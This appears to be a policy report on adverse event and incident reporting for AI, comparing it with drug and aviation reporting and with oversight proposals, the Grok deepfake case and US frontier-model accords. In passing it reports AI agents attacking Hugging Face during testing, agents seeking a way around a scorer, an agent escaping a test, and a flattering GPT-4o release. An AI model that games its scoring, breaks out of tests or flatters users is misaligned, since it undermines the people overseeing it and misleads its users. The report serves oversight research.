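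Most harmful drug reactions are never reported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median estimate of 94 percent unreported, which would mean about 17 reactions for every report. A legal duty to report does not solve the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting reactions to vaccines is mandatory.

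Incomplete reports can still save lives, as they did with RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach infection in infants. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. By July 1999, the national vaccine database had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, 12 of them in infants who fell ill within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and about 15 cases would have occurred by chance within a week of a dose. Although the count looked normal, officials knew that doctors report only some cases, and most of the reported cases had followed the first dose. They suspended the recommendation to use the vaccine while researchers compared vaccinated infants with others. Those studies confirmed the link, at roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October.

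The vaccine's trials had been too small to establish such a rare harm. Because people observed the harm after release, companies tested each of the next two rotavirus vaccines in trials of more than 60,000 infants before approval.

### AI-enabled devices and hospital reports

Manufacturers of medical devices must also report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The new database did not change that duty, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 AI-enabled devices in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025) and concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing their safety. Its categories suit sudden failures, such as a pump stopping, better than gradual ones, such as software becoming less accurate as a hospital's patients change. If an AI tool that reads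 scans starts to miss 3 percent of tumours instead of 2 percent, each miss will look like an ordinary error, and a radiologist will have no malfunction to report.

Hospitals have their own reporting systems, with disappointing results. The US health department's inspector general found in 2012 that these systems captured only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In 2015, Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting. They found some evidence that reports changed how particular wards worked, but little evidence that patients were better off. They recommended that clinical teams run the systems themselves, as part of wider safety programmes. This makes sense because reporting a fall helps only if someone then lowers the beds or changes the rounds.

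### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Airliners | Medicines | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Designs last for decades | The active ingredient stays the same | Developers may replace a model within months |
| Who can report | Trained crews and controllers | Companies, doctors and patients | Anyone, often without knowing which model they used |
| Recognising harm | Usually easy | Often needs a diagnosis | Often hard, as with a biased score or bad advice |
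| Exposure | Known from flight records | Estimated from sales and prescriptions | Known to some developers, who seldom publish it |
| Record of the event | Flight recorders and radar | Medical records | Detailed logs, unless someone deletes them or runs the model privately |
| Applying a remedy | Months or years to refit a fleet | Slow, because doctors have to change their habits | Hours or days for a hosted model; no recall of published weights |

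The first four rows suggest that reports will work less well for AI than for drugs. A doctor who suspects a drug can name it, and its ingredient will be the same next year. The doctor may not be able to name the model behind a pharmacy's chatbot, and that model may have changed by next year. Even if a parent told the doctor about the chatbot's advice, the doctor might report an overdose under the medicine's name without mentioning the chatbot.

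Disproportionality analysis could help with the missing exposure figures. If 2 percent of the complaints about one chatbot concerned wrong doses, compared with 0.5 percent for the others, a regulator would have a reason to look more closely, even without knowing how many people used each one. But because chatbots are updated often, there would still be few reports about each version.

The last two rows show AI's advantages. A developer can search millions of conversations for the same mistake and correct a hosted model for everyone within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A drug company cannot change tablets that patients already have at home. But good records did not prevent the collision over the Potomac. The FAA had evidence of a problem, as did the OpenAI staff who noticed their agents' message board in May 2026, but in both cases the evidence did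 not lead to action in time.

### The case for adverse event reporting for AI

Gailmard and colleagues argue that governments know much less than companies about how AI fails, and that reporting would address this. They reviewed 21 studies of reporting systems and compared 11 American systems, from vaccines to cybersecurity. They recommend starting with a narrow list of severe events and revising it regularly, making reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, protecting those who report honestly, and sharing data with other agencies and the public. They would route reports through existing bodies where possible, so the FDA would receive reports about AI in medical devices.

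Bommasani and colleagues, whom California's governor asked for advice in 2024, make a similar proposal. They add that agencies may already have the legal power to deal with many of the harms that reports reveal. They also expect reporting to cost less than other regulation, because companies have to file only when something goes wrong.

There is strong evidence that reports can reveal harms nobody thought to look for, and RotaShield is a clear example. Outsiders can find such harms too. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project in which academic researchers investigated reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants, found some sooner than the FDA did, and prompted label changes.

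The evidence that reporting reduces harm overall is much weaker. Gailmard and colleagues write that anonymous reporting has significantly improved aviation's safety culture, but their source is a NASA report on NASA's own system. Their comparison of the 11 systems covers features such as legal protection and public access, not how much harm each prevented. They acknowledge that figures on use are lacking and that a narrow list may leave out existing harms such as bias.

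Aviation is also a limited precedent for protecting AI companies. NASA's system protects individuals who fear for their licences, and it excludes accidents. It supports protecting an engineer who reports a near miss, but offers little evidence on whether to protect a developer whose product has hurt someone. Gailmard and colleagues would extend a safe harbour to companies that report promptly, unless they were wilfully negligent. Pilots' willingness to report does not show whether this would work.

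Storing reports costs less than dealing with them. The FDA's seven databases cost about $37 million a year to operate, or roughly $6 per report. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reporting would cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, including the cost of reviewing reports. They think the benefits probably far exceed that. The FAA and the hospitals show how easily those benefits are lost when nobody is responsible for acting on the reports.

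Bommasani and colleagues also suggest exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary. The history of medicines is a good argument against this. RotaShield had passed its trials, and a developer whose tests missed a fault will be as confident as one whose model has no fault.

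## Who should watch, who should investigate and who should act

Dealing with a harm involves four jobs: watching for it, receiving and analysing reports, investigating serious cases, and ordering a response. In the invented pharmacy case, the chain did all four itself. Its pharmacists heard from parents, its engineers found the confusion over units, and its managers added the form. But if the managers had rejected the form because they thought it would drive away too many customers, nobody in the story could have overruled them.

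Watching, investigating and acting require different strengths, and some of these conflict. A watcher needs access to the system or to the people it affects, while an investigator needs expertise and independence. Whoever orders a response needs legal power and has to use it quickly. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA cannot suspend their licences, so an agency that wants frank reports may have to leave punishment to another agency. Coverage matters for all three jobs, because a harm that no one is assigned to handle may go unanswered.

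### What each candidate can do

Developers have the best access to a hosted model and can change it within hours, but they are also the least independent, because any fault they find is their own. Deployers hear from customers and understand the setting where the system is used, but they can't see other companies' systems. A pharmacy chain, for example, cannot tell whether a rival's chatbot makes the same mistake. Both developers and deployers should watch their own systems and respond first, but someone else should decide whether the response was good enough.

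Sector regulators are well placed to order changes. NHTSA could demand Waymo's records and threaten a large fine, while the Austin school district could only issue tickets. A medicines regulator also knows which doses are dangerous. But one general-purpose chatbot may give medical, legal and financial advice, and no sector regulator covers all three.

Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's centre for advanced AI, specialise in testing models and mostly depend on agreements with developers. Stein and colleagues suggest extending these agreements to data on how people use models after release. They warn that this relies on goodwill, so the most cooperative companies may supply most of the information. An institute could then know very little about careless companies.

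The EU AI Office has specialists and the legal power to demand documents and fine developers, but it has been slow so far. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the Office began investigating only in October, after it judged the company's report insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. California's Office of Emergency Services is better prepared for urgent events because it already coordinates hospitals, police and utilities, though its staff have no particular reason to know why a model failed.

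Outside auditors can see a company's private records if their contract allows it, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Insurers have money at stake, and Hoefer thinks incident records would help them judge which controls reduce risk. An insurer could then charge less to a deployer that tests every model update. This works only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. If companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other systems, as Fischer and Presta argue, they have little reason to insure against such break-ins.

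Non-profit investigators and journalists have found much of what the public knows about harm from AI, but they rely on public evidence or work by invitation. International bodies can compare countries, as the OECD does with its incident monitor, but cannot demand a company's logs.

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Independence | Legal power | Speed | Coverage | Best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
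| Developers | High for hosted models | High | Low | Over their own products | Hours to weeks | Their own models | Watching, first response |
| Deployers | Their own customers | High on the setting | Low | Over their own service | Hours to weeks | Their own users | Watching, first response |
| Sector regulators | Can demand records | High in their field | Fairly high | Strong in their field | Weeks to months | One industry | Ordering a response |
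| Government AI institutes | Mostly by agreement | High on models | Moderate | Little | Days to months | Mainly the most capable models | Analysing reports |
| EU AI Office | Can demand records | High on models | Fairly high | Strong | Months | General-purpose models in the EU | Investigating, ordering a response |
| State emergency agencies | Reports they receive | High on emergencies | High | Little over models | Hours to days | One state | Receiving urgent reports |
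| Industry bodies | What members share | High | Low | None | Potentially hours | Members | Passing on warnings |
| Outside auditors | Set by contract | Varies | Depends on who pays | None | Set by contract | Their clients | Checking controls |
| Insurers | What customers disclose | High on pricing risk | Moderate | Can refuse cover | Usually yearly | Their customers | Rewarding care |
| Non-profits and journalists | Public evidence, or by invitation | Varies | High unless they need access | None | Days to months | Mostly visible harms | Finding harms, investigating |
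| International bodies | Mostly public reports | Broad | Moderate | None over companies | Slow to agree | Many countries | Comparing and sharing |

No candidate is strong in every column. Five proposals would fill the gaps in different ways.

### Government-led monitoring

Stein and colleagues want governments to lead because charities and academics lack the access and capacity to monitor AI on their own. A government can make reporting compulsory, receive voluntary reports as a neutral party, and pay for someone to follow them up. It could start cheaply by having officials collect public accounts of harm. Later it could add an ombudsman for citizens' complaints, compulsory reporting of major incidents, and a combined record of the reports sector regulators have received.

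Governments would also ask companies for data on exposure, such as how many people use a model, in which industries and for what purposes. Stein and colleagues cite the UK's Office for National Statistics, which can require businesses to answer its surveys. For the pharmacy chatbot, such data might show that 30 other chains use the same model to answer questions about doses.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal depends on officials knowing what to ask for. They recommend requesting one piece of data, checking whether it was useful, and then deciding what to request next. This is slow, but it would keep an inexperienced agency from collecting large amounts of data that nobody uses.

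### A central reporting system in the UK

In *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane worries that the UK government learns about new AI harms from the news. Existing regulators collect some reports, but Shaffer Shane expects them to miss harms from the most advanced models. Other gaps include harms from companion chatbots and from the government's own use of AI, such as when software wrongly stops someone's benefits.

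The paper proposes a central system in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It would show ministers how well their rules work, help coordinate the response to a major incident, and look for early signs of larger harms. As first steps, the department would get public bodies to report their own AI failures, ask regulators where the worst gaps are, and perhaps pilot a database.

Starting with public services makes sense because ministers can tell their own departments to report without waiting for a new law. Officials would also learn from those reports what a usable reporting form looks like. But a government that collects reports on itself may be tempted to hide the embarrassing ones, so an outside body such as the national auditor should be able to read the reports.

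### A national security agency for AI incidents

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) focuses on attacks and accidents that could kill thousands of people. Developers would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is not too dangerous to release. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

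Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice break into a power company. If a researcher shows that it can, the developer has to tell a government agency within 24 hours of finding out, even though nobody has attacked anything. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and examine the model. It could then require all relevant developers to improve their security, including those that had no incident.

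Ortega justifies each step by comparing it with American aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms. In aviation, the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules, whereas Ortega's agency would do both. That could save time in an emergency, but engineers may speak less freely to an investigator who can also impose costly changes.

Ortega's definition of an incident includes near misses without requiring legislators to list them. But because the developer writes the claims, few events would be reportable under a vague national security case. Someone outside the company would have to approve the claims first. As written, the proposal applies only to models released to the public, so it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during tests.

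### Sharing led by the industry

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for the safety and security purposes listed in the agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping voluntary information sharing separate from reporting to governments, because companies will share less if they fear fines, lawsuits or helping a competitor. It therefore argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than compulsory reports do, and that sharing a warning should not trigger a duty to report.

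A voluntary channel could be the fastest way to warn other developers about a new way to bypass safeguards. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. Its members also stand to gain from a narrow reporting law. If near misses go only to the Forum, neither the public nor a victim such as Hugging Face will learn from them. A developer could instead warn its competitors privately on the first day and send the regulator a short report a month later.

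The Forum warns that a government can require reports without being able to act on them, and this is hard to dispute. The FAA had years of data on close encounters between aircraft near Washington before the collision over the Potomac.

### A permanent investigation board

A permanent board would choose its own cases and build expertise from one investigation to the next. The idea has a precedent in computer security. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* reports on a 2021 Harvard workshop about an NTSB-style investigator for cyber incidents. Congress and the Biden administration were interested in setting one up.

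An AI board would need a legal right of access to logs, staff and working copies of models. Otherwise the developer could still set the terms of an investigation, as OpenAI did for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Like NASA, the board should leave punishment to a regulator. But if it could only make recommendations, regulators could ignore them, as the FAA did when the NTSB urged it to require better collision warnings. A law could require the responsible regulator to accept or reject each recommendation publicly within, say, 90 days. The regulator could still reject good advice, but it would have to give reasons that Congress or a court could examine.

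Much of what these proposals recommend could coexist. Government data requests would support monitoring, a central office would receive reports, a board would investigate and regulators would give orders, while developers continued to warn one another. The main conflict is over near misses. The Forum would mostly leave them to voluntary channels, while Ortega would require them to be reported whenever they weaken a safety claim.

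### The Grok images

A case from early 2026 shows where such arrangements do and do not help. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. Around the end of 2025, people used that account to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children.

Outsiders could see the harm because Grok published the images on X. The non-profit AI Forensics used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, published between 25 December and 1 January, to study the images. According to Computer Weekly, 53 percent of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of these showed people who presented as women. The first figure gave a rough idea of the scale of the harm before any regulator had opened an investigation, but it does not measure abuse, since some people may have asked for swimwear pictures of themselves. AI Forensics could not have counted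 images made in private conversations.

The British response is the easiest to follow because Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, published updates as it went. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) adds the deadline Ofcom gave X.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into whether X has complied with the Online Safety Act |
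| 15 January | Ofcom notes that X has announced measures to stop the Grok account making intimate images of people, and continues its investigation |
| 3 February | Ofcom explains the limits of the Act where chatbots are concerned |
| 9 September | Ofcom warns companies that they have only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes |
| 14 October | Ofcom publishes another update on the investigation |
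| 2 December | The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent begins to apply |

Ofcom opened a formal investigation a week after first contacting X, and X announced its measures within another three days. X also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. It later limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

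Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, notes that it could also ask a court to disrupt the service. But the press and the public were also pressing X at the time, so the timing alone does not show that X responded because of Ofcom's powers.

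Finding out what went wrong took much longer. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* says the next formal step after January was a provisional decision, and Ofcom was still publishing updates in October. The delay is not necessarily a failure, because a company can turn off a feature the same day, while a regulator that may impose a huge fine has to give the company a chance to answer the evidence.

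A harder problem was that the law did not cover all of Grok. On 3 February, Ofcom explained the limits on how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content with one another, so it covers a picture that Grok posts on X but may not cover the same picture if a user makes it privately in a separate app. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation, and the government planned to ban "nudification" tools. Burton points out that such a ban might not clearly cover a general-purpose system like Grok.

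None of the five proposals would have solved all of this. Ortega's agency would have had no role, because the images did not threaten national security. The Forum's agreement covers large-scale dangers and security weaknesses, and xAI does not belong to the Forum. A central reporting office would have helped victims find the right regulator, but Ofcom already knew about the images by 5 January. A board might have explained sooner why the safeguards were missing. Stein and colleagues' data requests would have been most useful afterwards, because daily counts of blocked and completed image requests could show whether X's measures worked.

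Ofcom already uses regular data in this way for another harm on the same platform. X sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag, and Ofcom received the first by October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom still had serious concerns, although X was moderating content faster. Without the data, Ofcom might have accepted a promise to improve and ended the matter.

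### The American arrangement

The US government relies mainly on cooperation from companies. In June 2026, an executive order authorised the NSA to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told the agency to set up a process for developers to voluntarily submit these models for review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with no formal requirements for developers.

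NIST's centre had no role in that order, even though it is the government's main group of AI testing specialists. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes an argument for using such specialists more. Developers have good reasons to warn about their models, but they also profit from making them sound powerful, so the government needs to be able to evaluate the models itself. In October, the centre did help write the federal practices for incidents during training and testing. Those practices, which are also voluntary, advise developers to run incident drills and work with independent auditors.

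On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the parties describe it as "morally binding" and that it leaves room for later federal legislation.

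The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs this task force. Emil Michael, who is designing the federal process for reporting incidents, is a vice chair. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to do:

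- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- by the same date, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due. Stan also notes that they have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports that the White House has described the controls as a way to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. An auditor who checked only those two things would have no reason to look at Grok's images or a chatbot's advice on doses.

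The companies will also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain if the government required accreditation, but the question is good. Without a common standard, a company could hire the firm that promises the easiest inspection, and the public could not compare the results.

Conventional security auditors may be able to do much of the work. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that badly built test environments caused the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented these failures. If so, an auditor who has never trained a model could still have found the weak points. But a more secure environment would not have removed the impossible tasks that led OpenAI's agents to look for a way around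 the scorer. An audit team therefore also needs people who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour.

The accord mainly adds watchers inside the companies, and the task force is building a way to receive reports. Neither gives anyone new power to investigate a company against its will or order it to change a model. Thallam suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime, which would at least replace the voluntary promises with a legal duty.

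### What NIST heard about incident management

Much of the practical groundwork is also unfinished. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in response to a federal directive, and it published a report on the workshop that November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Participants discussed current practice, gaps in preparation and response, and who is responsible for what.

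NIST's *AI Incident Management* describes two lines of work that the agency presented at the workshop. One would update existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, especially where they threaten national security or public safety.

An attack on a company's model should be easier to handle, because the company can build on procedures it already uses for other software. Dangerous advice from a model is harder because every computer may be working normally, and the security team may not think the problem is theirs. NIST plans new resources to help developers prepare for incidents, but it cannot make anyone follow its guidance, so a regulator or a contract would have to require developers to do so.

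### Self-reporting and weak public capacity

Governments cannot inspect every system themselves, so they need companies' reports. But companies decide what to disclose, and a small agency may not be able to tell whether a report is complete or selective.

Random inspection can help even a small agency. Suppose a developer hides 20 reportable incidents in a year, and inspectors examine a random tenth of its logs. If each incident independently has a 10 percent chance of being in the sample, and inspectors recognise any they see, they have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If the developer hid only one incident, the chance of finding it would be 10 percent. Random inspection therefore discourages routine concealment, but reports from whistleblowers and victims remain important for detecting rare events.

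The agency also needs enough people to read the reports it receives. If it receives 600 a month and each takes five hours to analyse, it needs 20 analysts working 150 hours a month each. With only five, it could analyse 150 reports and would leave 450 unread. But the same five could give every report a ten-minute first reading and still have time to analyse the 130 most worrying in full. A government that can't afford 20 analysts can still run a useful system if it accepts that most reports will get only a quick look.

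Stein and colleagues suggest that governments can hire such people, fund outside groups or encourage a market for independent monitoring. Outside groups may be quicker to start, but the agency still needs some experts of its own to judge whether its contractors have done good work.

### How watchers become dependent

A watcher can lose its independence even if no one is corrupt. An auditor who depends on one client for a third of its income will hesitate to report that client's worst failure. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right. One remedy is for companies to pay into a common fund and for a public agency to assign the auditors, who would then risk more by doing a poor job than by annoying a client.

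Public agencies can become dependent as well. An institute that tests models by agreement may soften a report to keep its access. Officials may also be reluctant to suspend a model they use in their own operations. In June 2026, the White House set deadlines for deploying AI across the military and intelligence agencies, according to Axios. The head of an umbrella office for those intelligence agencies now chairs the task force on AI safety. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research face similar pressure over access when a developer can decide whether to invite them back.

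No single rule prevents all of this, but it helps to have several watchers who depend on different people. A company may be able to pressure its auditor and an institute that needs its cooperation, but it will find it much harder to influence a newspaper, a court and a foreign regulator at the same time. The law can support these watchers by protecting whistleblowers and giving qualified researchers a right to certain data, so that a developer cannot end the researchers' access because it dislikes a finding.

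### One central body or many specialists

A central office can see a pattern that specialists miss. Suppose the model behind the pharmacy chatbot also confuses pounds and kilograms in a vet's chatbot and in an app for bodybuilders. The medicines regulator might hear about the children, a veterinary body about the dogs and a consumer agency about the bodybuilders. Only someone who receives all three reports could find the common fault and tell the developer.

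The staff of a central office would know less than a pharmacist about what dose of a medicine is dangerous, and they could become a bottleneck. Moving every power to a new agency would also take years and leave existing regulators unsure of their role.

A better arrangement would have one central office receive reports and leave the power to order changes mainly to specialist regulators. The office would give each event one reference number and send it to every regulator concerned. If none of them accepted the case within two days, the office would have to deal with it itself. This rule matters most for systems like the separate Grok app, where each regulator may reasonably conclude that another regulator is responsible. The office would need some legal powers of its own to act on the cases left to it.

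### Secrecy and public learning

Some incident reports explain how to repeat the misuse they describe, and Stein and colleagues note that such records could help attackers. They also warn that when governments promised full confidentiality to companies in other industries, commercial interests conflicted with public safety.

Security agencies are used to handling dangerous information, which is an argument for giving them a role. But a pharmacist or a website owner cannot learn from a classified report. Civilian regulators can be secretive too. When Ofcom received a freedom-of-information request about X's response to its enquiries, it cited an absolute exemption, so it did not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

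Most reports can be split by audience. After an agent escapes from a test, the technical details can go only to the maintainer of the faulty software until it is repaired, while other developers learn what triggered the behaviour and which safeguard failed. The public needs to know that the incident happened, who was affected and whether the cause has been fixed. A law could require the information for the public to be published automatically after, for example, 90 days, unless an independent official agrees to an extension. The agency could still protect a real secret, but only with that official's permission.

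### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see most of the model's use, but others may still be able to. Stein and colleagues point out that many businesses run open-weight models on computers rented from cloud companies, which receive and process the data. Those companies could report how widely a model is used and respond when someone traces an attack to one of their customers. They should not read every conversation, since their customers expect privacy and most have done nothing wrong.

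Nobody can watch the people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Banks, hospitals and other targets will be the first to see harm from these models, so a reporting system must accept reports from organisations that do not know which model was involved. The targets will also have to carry out most of the response. An agency that finds fraudsters using an open-weight model can still warn banks within a day and ask the developer to delay its next release.

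### Countries without an AI authority

In a country with no AI regulator, existing agencies can do some of the work. A medicines agency can warn pharmacies about a chatbot, a data protection office can investigate fake intimate images, and a consumer agency can collect complaints. Small countries could share a technical laboratory while each keeps the power to act under its own law.

Copying richer countries' institutions may not be enough for poorer countries. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. A board can't do much good if nobody has the money to repair roads or enforce new rules. For a country with few inspectors, a complaints phone line and one official to whom foreign developers must respond may be a better first investment than a full AI agency.

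Smaller countries benefit when a developer fixes a model for everyone, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. They benefit much less when a company changes its product only where the law requires it. X's geographical block applied in countries where the images were illegal. Unless another restriction stopped them, users elsewhere could still make such images, including of people in countries with the block. Regulators with enough power to negotiate a fix could therefore ask for it to apply worldwide, and a company that has already built it would usually have little technical reason to refuse.
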